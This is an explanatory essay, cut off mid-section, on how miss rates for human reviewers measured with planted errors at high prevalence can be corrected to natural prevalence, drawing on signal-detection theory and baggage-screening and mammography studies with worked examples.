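# Correcting miss rates measured at high seeded prevalence back to natural prevalence

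## Why a miss rate measured with planted errors does not carry over to ordinary work

Organisations that rely on people to find rare things, such as errors in documents, tumours in scans or weapons in luggage, often test those people by planting targets and counting how many they miss. Suppose half the items in a test are flawed, and a reviewer misses 20% of the flawed ones. If about 2% of items are flawed in the reviewer's ordinary work, the miss rate there is probably higher than 20%, because people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. How to estimate the ordinary miss rate from the test result is unsettled. Most of the evidence comes from people searching images, so any conclusion about someone who reads contracts or code is an extrapolation.

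### Why testers make targets common

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a target, and natural prevalence is that share in ordinary work, with no planted targets. A seeded item is one in which a tester has planted a known target. The hit rate is the share of target-containing items that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer passes as clean, so the two add up to one. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags.

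A miss rate can change with prevalence because reviewers do not apply a fixed threshold for flagging errors. If they did, doubling the number of flawed items would double both hits and misses, and the miss rate, as defined here, would stay the same.

Testers plant targets because collecting enough natural ones requires far more items. At 1% prevalence, it takes about 10,000 items to gather 100 targets; at 50%, it takes 200. Even 100 targets give only a rough estimate. If the true miss rate is 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 12% and 28%. With 20 targets, the standard error is 9 points, which is barely precise enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one.

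*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. For breast screening in North America, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives three or four cancers per 1,000 women, or 100 cancers in every 25,000 to 33,000 cases. Wolfe notes that a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year.

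Natural targets also come without labels. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) points out that a screening centre learns it missed a cancer only when the woman develops symptoms or the next screening round finds the tumour, up to three years later. Planting targets solves both problems, because the tester can plant many of them and knows which cases contain them.

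### The low-prevalence effect

The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when targets become rare. The standard figures come from *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Volunteers with no professional search training looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent grey pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays held one, 16% at 10% prevalence, and 30% at 1% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, each volunteer searched 2,000 displays, only 20 of which held a tool.

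That task was rather artificial. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010) reports a replication closer to a real job, in which people searched X-ray images of baggage for guns and knives. The experimenters assembled the virtual bags from X-rays of weapons and other objects, with 3 to 18 objects in each. The searchers missed 18% of the weapons at 50% prevalence and 40% at 1%.

These experiments give two quite different multipliers, so neither can be assumed to apply to other test results. Misses rose by a factor of 4.3 in the tool search and 2.2 in the baggage search. Applied to the manager's 20%, those factors give 86% and 44%.

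Haste alone does not seem to explain the extra misses, so telling people to slow down is unlikely to eliminate them. In the baggage experiments, searchers who were warned when they declared bags clean too quickly took about 0.7 seconds longer over those decisions, but they still missed 40% of the weapons at 2% prevalence. Some misses may be accidental, because people who have pressed the "clean" key hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it by mistake. In the experiments that Kunar and colleagues review, a key for correcting one's last answer removed part of the effect, but later studies found that the effect remained after they had accounted for such slips.

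The effect also appears outside the student laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists trained radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards among the people who show it. Clinical results are more mixed, and Kunar and colleagues cite several studies in which changing prevalence had little or no effect on medical readers.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that prevalence had no reliable effect on misses when searchers received no feedback. This matters for reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right. The source is a conference abstract, so it deserves limited weight, but it is a reason to say that the manager's 20% is probably, rather than certainly, too low.

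### Evidence and thresholds

Signal-detection theory is the usual way of describing what changes when targets become rare. It starts from the idea that each item leaves the reviewer with some amount of evidence that the item is flawed. Clean items mostly leave a little and flawed items mostly leave more, but both vary, and the two distributions overlap. A clean paragraph with an odd turn of phrase can look worse than a flawed paragraph whose mistake is well hidden. No reviewer can sort such items perfectly. The reviewer can only choose a threshold, flag everything above it and pass everything below it. (The literature calls this threshold the criterion.)

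In the simplest version both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution for clean items has its centre at 0 and the distribution for flawed items has its centre at a value called d′, pronounced "d-prime". The larger d′ is, the less the two overlap. If the reviewer's threshold is λ, then

- false-alarm rate = Φ(−λ)
- hit rate = Φ(d′ − λ)
- miss rate = Φ(λ − d′)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Going the other way, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ.

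If the manager's reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of the clean items in the test, then d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and the threshold was 1.28. The table keeps d′ at 2.12 and varies only the threshold.

| Threshold λ | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 31% | 95% | 5% |
| 1.28 (the test) | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 55% | 45% |
| 2.50 | 0.6% | 35% | 65% |

A reviewer who raises the threshold from 1.28 to 2.00 misses more than twice as many flawed items, even though they are no worse at telling flawed items from clean ones. The value 2.00 is only an illustration, and how far real reviewers raise their thresholds has to be measured.

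Reviewers have a motive to raise their thresholds when flaws are rare. In the test, 5,000 of 10,000 items would be flawed, and the reviewer would flag 4,000 of those along with 500 clean items, so 89% of the flags would be right. In ordinary work, 200 of 10,000 items are flawed. A reviewer who kept the same threshold would flag 160 of them along with 980 clean items, and 86% of the flags would be wrong. Few people will be wrong that often without starting to require better evidence. The threshold can also shift the other way. Wolfe describes experiments at very high prevalence in which observers missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms.

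Each row of the table is a point on the reviewer's ROC curve, the set of hit and false-alarm rates the reviewer can reach by moving the threshold. The area under the curve is a second measure of detectability, which is how well the reviewer can tell flawed items from clean ones regardless of their willingness to flag. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item gives the reviewer stronger evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen clean one. The area is 0.5 for a reviewer who guesses, 1 for one who never confuses the two, and 0.93 for the reviewer in the table. In practice, the distributions of evidence for flawed and clean items often have unequal spreads, which the zROC slope measures and which complicate any recalculation of the threshold.

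A hit rate by itself does not determine detectability. If the reviewer had wrongly flagged 1% of the clean items, the same 80% hit rate would have meant a d′ of 3.17, and with 30% it would have meant 1.37. A tester who records only the catches therefore cannot calculate d′. Finding the same area under the ROC curve at high and low prevalence also does not show that the miss rate is the same, since a reviewer can move along one curve from 20% misses to 45%. One of the clinical studies that Kunar and colleagues cite as evidence that prevalence has little effect used this measure.

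As Wolfe notes, "sensitivity" usually means d′ to psychologists and the hit rate to physicians. A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake a finding of unchanged "sensitivity" for one of unchanged misses.

### When the reviewer stops looking

The account so far treats an item as a single piece of evidence. But someone searching a suitcase looks at one object after another, judges each, and eventually gives up and passes the bag. The quitting threshold is the point at which a reviewer stops searching an item and passes it as clean.

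Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argued that prevalence affects both the threshold for judging each object the searcher attends to and the threshold for ending the search. When they varied prevalence, searchers changed how willing they were to say "target" and how long they took before saying that there was none. Their d′ and the time they took to find a target that was there did not change. A model with a single overall threshold did not fit these results.

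Eye-tracking supports the idea that people search for less time as targets become rarer. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls. Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment in which most misses at low prevalence happened because the searcher quit before looking at the target. Quitting early is sensible in a way, because when targets are rare, answering that there is no target is nearly always right, even after a careless look.

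The distinction matters when correcting a miss rate. A lower threshold for flagging might have caught a flaw that the reviewer looked at and let pass, but it would not have caught one on a page the reviewer never reached.

Suppose that in the test the reviewer looks at the flawed part of 95% of flawed items and flags 84% of the flaws looked at, for a hit rate of about 80%. If those figures fall to 80% and 70% in ordinary work, the hit rate is 56% and the miss rate is 44%. The miss rate would also be about 44% if the reviewer still looked at 95% but flagged only 59% of the flaws looked at, so one can't tell from the miss rate alone whether both figures fell or only the second.

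### Three sources of the gap

Let M(p) be the miss rate at prevalence p. The manager has observed M(0.50) = 0.20 and wants M(0.02). In general, a test measures M at the seeded prevalence, but its user wants M at the natural prevalence. The two may differ partly because, in ordinary work, the reviewer may demand more evidence before flagging and may stop searching sooner.

The remaining source of bias is the item mix, meaning the distribution of difficulty and type among the errors. It would bias the result even if the reviewer behaved identically in the test and at work. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones. If three quarters of the planted errors are easy, the test gives a miss rate of 20%. If only 40% of the natural errors are easy, the true rate is 34%. Conversely, a tester who plants unusually hard errors will overstate the miss rate. The test result alone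 does not show which way the bias runs.

In baggage screening, some types of target are much rarer than others. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010) observe in *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items* that passengers often leave razor blades in their bags by accident but hardly ever pack an explosive. In their experiment, 18 volunteers searched X-ray images for metal weapons, for improvised bombs, or for both at once. Half the images in every session contained a target, but in some of the two-target sessions one type appeared in 45% of images and the other in 5%.

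The overall error rates and thresholds did not differ reliably between the groups that saw different mixtures, yet how common each type was did affect how well the searchers found it. So a test can match the overall prevalence of ordinary work and still misstate the miss rate for the rare kind of error, which may be the kind that matters most. (With six people in each group, the absence of an overall difference is not strong evidence.)

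Detectability can also fall when people have to search for more than one type of target. Godwin and colleagues found a d′ of 2.4 when people searched only for metal weapons, 2.2 when they searched only for bombs and 1.8 when they searched for both. If a test plants only one kind of error and the reviewer can find out which kind, it may therefore overstate detectability for work in which anything could be wrong.

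### What the gap costs

In 10,000 ordinary items at 2% prevalence, 200 are flawed. If the reviewer misses 20% of them, as in the test, 40 errors remain. If the reviewer misses 40%, as the baggage searchers did at the same prevalence, 80 remain. A manager who relied on the test to promise customers no more than one error in 250 items would then be delivering one in 125.

Adding a second reviewer makes the miscalculation worse. If two reviewers err independently and each misses 20% of the errors, 4% survive, or 8 in 10,000 items. If each misses 40%, 16% survive, or 32 in 10,000. The planned figure was too low by a factor of two with one reviewer and is too low by a factor of four with two. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* reports that when two people searched the same bags, their joint error rate was only slightly lower than one person's,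 and the extra misses at low prevalence were not independent. The number of surviving errors would therefore be between 32 and the 80 that a single reviewer would miss.

The same problem arises for people who label data for AI systems or check what those systems produce. Labelling projects often score their workers on planted items with known answers, and a rare category can easily be more common among those items than among real ones. For people who check output, errors also become rarer as the system improves, and if the low-prevalence effect applies, they will miss a growing share of those that remain. It is less clear whether the effect does apply. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists tasks in which researchers have found it, among them searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of disease in mammograms and skin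 images. These tasks are all visual, and checking a model's written answer is a different kind of task. Epping and colleagues' field experiment on labelling comes closer. A result from Kunar and colleagues is also suggestive. Volunteers given computer prompts that marked suspicious areas of a mammogram missed fewer cancers when the prompt was right, but missed a large proportion when it was wrong.

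### Four ways to proceed

There are four main views on what the manager should do. The first is to assume that detectability stays the same, work out how far the reviewer's threshold should move when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, and compute the new miss rate from that. The second is to report the whole trade-off curve between hits and false alarms instead of a single miss rate. The third is to test the reviewer at several prevalence levels, fit a curve to the results and extend it down to 2%. The fourth is to distrust all such corrections and measure misses at natural prevalence, however many items and however much time that takes.

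## First view: keep detectability fixed and recompute the threshold

Suppose that rarity changes only how much evidence a reviewer demands before flagging. Then the ROC curve measured in a test at 50% prevalence still applies in ordinary work, but the reviewer operates at a lower point on it, with lower false-alarm and hit rates. To find that point, the manager needs only some arithmetic and perhaps records the firm already keeps.

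The premise that detectability stays fixed has some laboratory support. In *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence* (2025), 75 people made perceptual judgements after cues that signalled a high or a low probability. Their thresholds, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions of evidence, averaged 0.70 after a low-probability cue and −0.03 after a high-probability one. The cues had no significant effect on d′. But a cue is milder than a week of almost uninterrupted clean items, so this result doesn't show whether detectability stays the same when targets are actually rare. Caruso and colleagues examined that question in a meta-analysis.

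### The curve as a straight line

Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. If both distributions of evidence are normal, converting the two rates to z-scores straightens the ROC curve into a line:

z(H) = a + s·z(F)

The slope s is the standard deviation of the evidence from clean items divided by the standard deviation of the evidence from flawed ones. The intercept a sets the height of the line, and a higher line means a better reviewer. When the two standard deviations are equal, s = 1 and a = d′. A test that records only flags gives a single point on the line, so the tester must assume or measure s before calculating a.

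If s differs from 1, the quantity z(H) − z(F) changes as the reviewer slides along the line, so d′ no longer measures detectability alone. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, recommend calculating a second measure alongside it:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

The expression in square brackets equals a, so d_a is the same everywhere on the line. When s = 1, d_a equals d′.

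The worked example uses the manager's reviewer, who had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% in the test. Natural prevalence is still 2%, and we now add that the reviewer flags 2% of clean items in ordinary work. All of these figures are assumed, so the answers below illustrate the method but don't estimate anything about real reviewers.

### Predicting how far the threshold moves

One way to find the new point is to predict it from the change in prevalence. The prediction uses β, the likelihood ratio at the threshold: how many times more often flawed items produce exactly that much evidence than clean items do. A reviewer with β = 1 flags anything that looks more like a flawed item than a clean one, and a reviewer with β = 10 wants odds of ten to one from the evidence alone. Under equal variance,

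ln β = [z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2

In the test, z(H) = 0.842 and z(F) = −1.282, so ln β = (1.642 − 0.708) / 2 = 0.47 and β is about 1.6.

An ideal observer, meaning one who gets the best possible results from imperfect evidence, sets β by the odds against a target and by what each kind of mistake costs. The formula in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* comes to this when applied to a reviewer:

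β = (share clean / share flawed) × (value of passing a clean item rather than flagging it / value of flagging a flawed item rather than passing it)

If the costs stay the same between test and work, only the first factor changes. The odds against a flaw go from 1:1 to 49:1, so ln β should rise by ln 49, or 3.89. To convert that into a move of the threshold, divide by d′, as *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* does for an observer who simply wants the largest share of right answers. The steps for the manager's reviewer are:

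1. As before, d′ is 2.12 and the threshold in the test was 1.28.
2. The full shift is 3.89 / 2.12 = 1.83, which puts the threshold at 3.11.
3. The miss rate is Φ(3.11 − 2.12) = Φ(0.99) = 84%.
4. With half the shift, the threshold rises by 0.92 to 2.20, and the miss rate is Φ(0.07) = 53%.

So the prediction depends heavily on how much of the ideal shift a real person makes. It also depends on how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. If that ratio is five times higher at work than in the test, the ideal rise in ln β falls from 3.89 to 2.28, and the predicted miss rate falls from 84% to 59%. The ratio could easily differ by that much if a miss in the test has no bad consequences.

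Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed the experiments that ran long blocks with unequal frequencies, including those in Green and Swets's 1966 textbook on signal detection. In most of them, people shifted their threshold less than the ideal observer would. Some of the studies suggested that this shortfall grows as the frequencies become more extreme. A few found the opposite error, with observers relying on the frequencies more than they should.

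An older experiment bears on the choice between a full and a half shift. In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, Healy and Kubovy (1977) showed Yale students five-digit numbers and asked whether each was the height of a man or of a woman, in tenths of a millimetre. Half the heights were men's in some blocks, and a quarter were in others. The students were told the proportions in a message before each block, took a short quiz to make sure they had read it, and learned the right answer after every trial. An ideal observer would have raised β from 1 in the half-men blocks to 3 in the quarter-men blocks. Even with all this information, the students raised it only from 1.26 to 1.65, about a quarter of the ideal shift on the logarithmic scale.

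A second group judged whether they had seen each number in a list a moment earlier, and their β was almost unchanged (1.36 and 1.35). In a follow-up experiment, the shift was roughly 15% of the ideal in both an easy and a hard version of the height task, and about 6% in the memory task. The shift grew with practice. By the last blocks of the easy version, β was 1.12 when half the heights were men's and 1.88 when a quarter were, which is close to half the ideal shift. These tasks involve no image search, which makes them interesting for people who review text, and they suggest that the size of the shift depends a good deal on the kind of judgement. But the odds in them changed by a factor of 3, compared with 49 in the manager's case, and the same fraction may not apply to the larger change.

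Newer work mostly agrees about the direction. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) tested around 200 people in each of five conditions and found thresholds less extreme than the ideal in all five, whether the experimenters had changed expectations or rewards. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) found that the shortfall grew as stimulus contrast fell. That makes sense, because the ideal move is ln 49 divided by d′, so a reviewer with poor evidence has to move the threshold further. A fraction measured on easy items may therefore be too high for hard ones.

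Maddox (2002), however, concluded in *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization* that people's thresholds are nearly optimal when one category is more common than the other, and depart from the optimum mainly when the payoffs are unequal. If so, the correction should be closer to the full shift.

However, even a nearly optimal reviewer could have almost any high miss rate. For the manager's reviewer at 2% prevalence, misses and false alarms together total about 190 per 10,000 items at a threshold of 2.5, about 175 at 2.9, and about 185 at 3.5. The reviewer would barely notice the difference, yet the miss rate runs from 65% to 92% over that range. Rahnev and Denison list this flatness among the proposed reasons why people stop short of the ideal threshold, because someone who adjusts by results gets very little feedback near the best point. Another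 proposed reason is that people overestimate small probabilities. An otherwise ideal reviewer who mistook the 2% prevalence for 5% would miss 71% of the errors instead of 84%.

Norton and colleagues (2019), in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, offer evidence that misjudged probabilities don't fully explain why people shift their thresholds too little. Their observers shifted too little both when they chose between two categories and when they set the threshold directly, but the shortfall was larger when they chose. Misjudged probabilities should have affected both tasks about equally. Probability matching, the habit of giving each answer as often as it is right, may explain the difference. A reviewer who did this would flag 2% of items because 2% are flawed. For the manager's reviewer, that gives a threshold of 2.28 and a miss rate of 56%. This is close to the half-shift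 figure, so assuming a half shift is reasonable but still a guess.

The method also needs the natural prevalence, which the manager usually knows only from the errors somebody caught. If the reviewer finds 106 of the 200 errors in 10,000 items and the manager assumes there were no others, prevalence appears to be 1.1%, and the half-shift prediction rises from 53% to 59%. A manager who knew the prevalence from another source would not need the theory, because dividing the confirmed catches by the number of flawed items gives the hit rate.

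### Reading the threshold off live false alarms

A better way to find the operating point starts with the false-alarm rate, which can be measured during ordinary work. Misses go unseen, but someone usually checks the flagged items. Sterchi and colleagues note that when an airport officer flags a bag, it goes to a secondary search, typically a swab for traces of explosive and a search by hand. Similarly, an editor looks at the sentence that a proofreader has marked. The live false-alarm rate is the number of flags that turn out to be wrong divided by the number of clean items.

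The false-alarm rate's denominator, the number of clean items, is slightly uncertain because the passed items include missed errors. At 2% prevalence this makes little difference. Dividing the reviewer's 196 false alarms by all 10,000 items instead of the 9,800 clean ones gives 1.96% instead of 2%.

With the false-alarm rate in hand, the rest follows from the line:

1. From the test, a = 0.842 + s × 1.282. That is 2.12 if s = 1 and 1.61 if s = 0.6.
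2. In ordinary work, z(F) = z(0.02) = −2.054.
3. If s = 1, z(H) = 2.12 − 2.05 = 0.07, so the hit rate is 53% and the miss rate 47%.
4. If s = 0.6, z(H) = 1.61 − 0.6 × 2.054 = 0.38, so the hit rate is 65% and the miss rate 35%.

The calculation didn't need the natural prevalence, the costs of mistakes or a theory of how people respond to rarity. All of these act through the threshold, which can be computed from the false-alarm rate. Under equal variance, the threshold rose from 1.28 to 2.05, or 42% of the ideal shift.

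The table compares the results with the predictions. For s = 0.6, the threshold no longer changes in proportion to ln β, so the predictions in the last column come from solving for the threshold that gives the required likelihood ratio.

| Assumption about the threshold | Miss rate if s = 1 | Miss rate if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 20% | 20% |
| Live false-alarm rate of 2% | 47% | 35% |
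| Half the ideal shift | 53% | 39% |
| Full ideal shift | 84% | 57% |

False alarms from live review can also rule out a bad prediction. Under equal variance, a reviewer who made the full threshold shift would raise about 9 false alarms in 9,800 clean items. This reviewer raised 196, so the predicted 84% miss rate cannot be right for them.

The weak point of anchoring is the clean items. The calculation treats the fall in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% as a change in the reviewer, but the material may have changed instead. Suppose the tester chose clean documents with odder phrasing and layouts than ordinary clean documents have. A reviewer who never moved the threshold would then raise fewer false alarms at work and still catch 80% of the errors, but the formula would give a miss rate of 47% instead of the true 20%. If the test's clean items are plainer than ordinary ones, the formula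 underestimates the miss rate. Drawing the test's clean items at random from ordinary work would fix this with fairly little effort.

That remedy has a small problem, because items drawn from ordinary work include some natural errors that nobody has found. If 2% of the "clean" items contain such errors, a careful reviewer with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of about 2.6%, because the reviewer rightly flags most of those items. Someone therefore has to check the flags in the test as well.

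Reviewers must also be looking for the same things in both settings. If they flag items in live work for reasons the test did not cover, such as house style, we can infer little about their threshold for errors from their live false alarms.

### Unequal spreads: the baggage experiments

In the worked example, changing the slope from 1 to 0.6 lowers the anchored miss rate from 47% to 35%. The method therefore requires knowing the slope, and the best evidence on its value comes from experiments by Sterchi and colleagues on airport security officers.

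They had reason to doubt the equal-variance model before they started, because in earlier baggage experiments that varied prevalence, the hit and false-alarm rates fell on lines with slopes near 0.6 (0.56 in Wolfe and Van Wert). A slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more across target bags than across clean bags. A plausible reason is that some weapons are obvious and some are nearly invisible. A shallow slope helps the manager, because even a very strict reviewer still flags the obvious targets. Raising the threshold therefore loses fewer hits than the equal-variance model predicts.

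The first experiment used instructions to shift the threshold and kept prevalence constant. Thirty-one certified officers examined 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, an improvised bomb or another prohibited item. Half of those items came from the airport's training system and half were new to the officers. In two of the four blocks, the officers were told to decide as they would at a checkpoint. In the other two, they were told to examine every object and pass a bag only if they could recognise each one as harmless. They received no feedback.

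Ten officers did not flag noticeably more bags under the second instruction, and Sterchi and colleagues left them out, since the purpose was to see what happens to the measures when a threshold does move. The remaining 21 produced these averages:

| | Normal decision | Cautious decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, familiar items | 79% | 90% |
| Hit rate, new items | 58% | 71% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 25% |
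| d′, familiar / new | 2.25 / 1.63 | 2.01 / 1.27 |
| d_a with s = 0.6, familiar / new | 2.03 / 1.28 | 2.08 / 1.19 |

Measured by d′, the officers became worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones when they took more care, and the drop was statistically significant for both kinds of item. With s = 0.6, there was no significant change. The second result is much more believable, because the officers spent longer on each bag under the cautious instruction (11.2 seconds against 6.8 for clean bags they passed correctly), and extra time should help if it has any effect.

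A′, an older measure that many researchers use because it seems to need no assumptions, fell as well, from 0.916 to 0.899 for familiar items and from 0.851 to 0.817 for new ones. It estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

One point cannot determine a curve, so the formula relies on an assumed one. That curve is symmetrical, much like the one behind d′, so the formula goes wrong in the same way.

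The averages also allow a rough test of the correction. We can treat the cautious condition as the "test" and predict the normal condition's miss rate using only its false-alarm rate. For familiar items, the equal-variance line predicts 27% and the line with slope 0.6 predicts 19%; the officers missed 21%. For new items, the predictions are 55% and 44%, and the officers missed 42%. The shallower line is within two points both times, although Sterchi and colleagues took the slope of 0.6 from earlier prevalence studies and did not fit it to these officers. Calculating from group averages can distort the shape of a curve, and these officers moved their threshold because they were asked to, but the test is close to what the manager wants to do.

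Eye-tracking gave some evidence that the instruction had changed decisions more than searching. The officers' eyes landed on the familiar items in 71% of target images under the normal instruction and 74% under the cautious one, and on the new items in 74% and 73%. Neither difference was significant. The measure is rough, since officers flagged 90% of the bags with familiar items while the tracker recorded them looking at the item in only 74%. Rarity may also differ from an instruction by making people stop searching early. A missed error that the reviewer never looked at does not fit well on any of these lines.

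With 128 images split between two instructions, each officer in this experiment saw only about 32 clean bags in each condition, so the slopes for individual officers were imprecise. For familiar items the mean slope was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.04), so equal variance could not be ruled out from the data for those items alone.

The second experiment therefore used more people and a different way of finding the slope. In it, 124 officers searched 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. None of these items had appeared in the officers' training. After each decision, the officers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Two officers' ratings could not yield a slope. The other 122 officers had an average hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, and their slopes averaged 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.60) with a median of 0.50. The z-scored points lay roughly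 on a straight line, as the formula requires.

Prevalence was 50% throughout the second experiment, so rarity could not have affected its slope, yet the slope is close to those from experiments that varied prevalence. This agreement supports the first view, because it would be expected if rarity moves people along the same curve that their confidence ratings trace. It does not prove the view, because two lines can have the same slope and lie at different heights. Sterchi and colleagues leave open whether confidence ratings can reliably predict what happens when prevalence changes.

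They also warn against using a slope of 0.5 or 0.6 everywhere. One study of newly trained officers found a lower d′ at low prevalence, which on a fixed curve would mean a slope above 1, though it could also mean that detection got worse. Other studies found that prevalence had no significant effect on d′, which is compatible with a slope of 1. The slope probably approaches 1 when a task is very hard, since a shallow line eventually implies that the reviewer flags clean items more often than flawed ones. They advise calculating detectability with s = 0.5 and again with s = 1, and treating the two results as bounds. Using the live false-alarm rate as the anchor, this gives a miss rate between 32% and 47% for the manager's reviewer.

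Nobody knows whether those bounds suit people who check contracts or code. If the slope is shallow because errors vary in difficulty, it will depend on which errors the tester plants. Planted typos that are all about equally hard to spot would tend to give a slope near 1, while natural errors might range from obvious to undetectable. A manager who measured the slope on those typos would then overestimate the natural miss rate, even if the rest of the calculation were right.

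### Getting the slope from a single test

With confidence ratings, the tester doesn't have to run the test again under a second instruction or at a second prevalence. The reviewer sorts every item into one of four grades, from "surely flawed" to "surely clean". A strict reviewer would flag only the items in the first grade, a moderate one those in the first two, and a lax one those in the first three. Each of these hypothetical reviewers has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which together give one point on the ROC curve. The counts below are invented, for 100 flawed and 100 clean items.

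| Grade | Flawed items | Clean items | Hit rate if this grade and those above count as flags | False-alarm rate, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely flawed | 65 | 2 | 65% | 2% |
| Probably flawed | 15 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| Probably clean | 10 | 20 | 90% | 30% |
| Surely clean | 10 | 70 | 100% | 100% |

The last row can't be used, because flagging everything always gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. The other three rows give z(H) values of 0.39, 0.84 and 1.28 and z(F) values of −2.05, −1.28 and −0.52. From the first point to the third, z(H) rises by 0.90 and z(F) by 1.53, so the slope is about 0.59. A proper analysis fits the line to all the counts at once by maximum likelihood, as Sterchi and colleagues did. Their officers answered yes or no and chose one of five confidence levels, which gave ten grades and therefore nine points per officer. Radiology studies that report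 the area under the ROC curve often already collect ratings of this kind.

In this invented case, the tester doesn't need the slope. The strict reviewer's false-alarm rate is 2%, the same as the live rate, so the tester can read the 65% hit rate and 35% miss rate directly from the table. This is much safer than extrapolating to 2% from a single point at 10%. Using the table this way assumes that a reviewer who raises the threshold at work flags the same items they would have called "surely flawed" in the test.

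Ratings also show whether the equal-variance model fits a given person. If it does, d′ is the same at every grade. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* applied this check to listeners comparing pieces of music and shows one participant who passes it and another who clearly fails. A single slope for a whole team may therefore fit some members badly.

### Very low false-alarm rates

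A test gives the least information at the strict end of the curve, where the manager most needs it. The 2% in the first row of the table comes from just two false alarms among 100 clean items. With one false alarm, z(F) would have been −2.33 and the slope 0.50; with four, they would have been −1.75 and 0.73. Two false alarms in 100 are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, or about −2.8 to −1.5 on the z scale.

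The trouble comes from the tail of the normal curve, where a tiny change in the false-alarm rate corresponds to a large change in z. Raising the rate from 30% to 31% moves z(F) by 0.03, while raising it from 1% to 2% moves z(F) by 0.27. With no false alarms at all, z(F) is minus infinity and the formula cannot be used.

Researchers usually correct for this with the log-linear rule, which adds half a flag to each count and one item to each total. Sterchi and colleagues used it in their first experiment. With 32 clean bags, an officer with no false alarms then gets a z(F) of −2.17 and an officer with one gets −1.69, so a single false alarm changes d′ by about half a unit. In their second experiment, they left points with no false alarms off the plot of average curves. This lowered the strictest average point, because it then included only officers who had raised a false alarm even at their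 highest confidence.

In live work, the manager's 9,800 clean items produce 196 false alarms, which gives z(F) a standard error of 0.03 and adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty to the miss rate. The test estimates z(F) less precisely. With 100 clean items and 10 false alarms, the standard error is 0.17, which adds about 7 percentage points of uncertainty to the corrected miss rate if s = 1 and about 4 if s = 0.6. Adding clean items to the test reduces that error, and the manager has plenty of them.

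## Second view: report the whole trade-off curve instead of a miss rate

People who evaluate medical imaging devices have a harder version of the manager's problem, because the diseases they test for may affect fewer than one patient in a hundred. They usually use enriched tests, in which targets are far more common than in practice. A common view in the field is that miss rates from enriched tests shouldn't be applied to the clinic, because readers (the doctors who interpret the images) set their thresholds differently there. On this view, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does still apply, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is also enough to judge whether one device or reader is better than another, which is what evaluators usually want to know.

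Testing at natural prevalence is expensive. The Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), which compared digital with film mammography, enrolled 49,528 women. Gallas, Chen and colleagues point out that a single manufacturer could not afford such a trial (*Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, 2019). Their laboratory study, VIPER, reused images from DMIST and needed 716 women and about 20,000 readings, compared with about 85,000 readings in DMIST (Gallas, *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, 2022).

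An AUC is also more precise than a hit rate from the same test, because it uses graded ratings of every case, while the hit rate uses only yes-or-no answers on the diseased ones. For VIPER's low-prevalence design, Gallas gives a standard error of 0.023 for the AUC and 0.038 for the hit rate. (The comparison flatters the AUC a little, since a useful AUC can only lie between 0.5 and 1.)

### AUC at different prevalence levels

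In 2003, Gur, Rockette and colleagues tested whether prevalence affects the AUC. They had 14 readers look for three lung conditions at five prevalence levels. Nodules and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) each ranged from 21% of cases down to 2%, and interstitial disease (which affects the tissue around the air sacs) from 28% down to 3%. The AUC did not differ significantly between levels. The lowest level is close to the manager's 2%, although images with at least one of the three conditions were more common than that, at up to 7% of cases.

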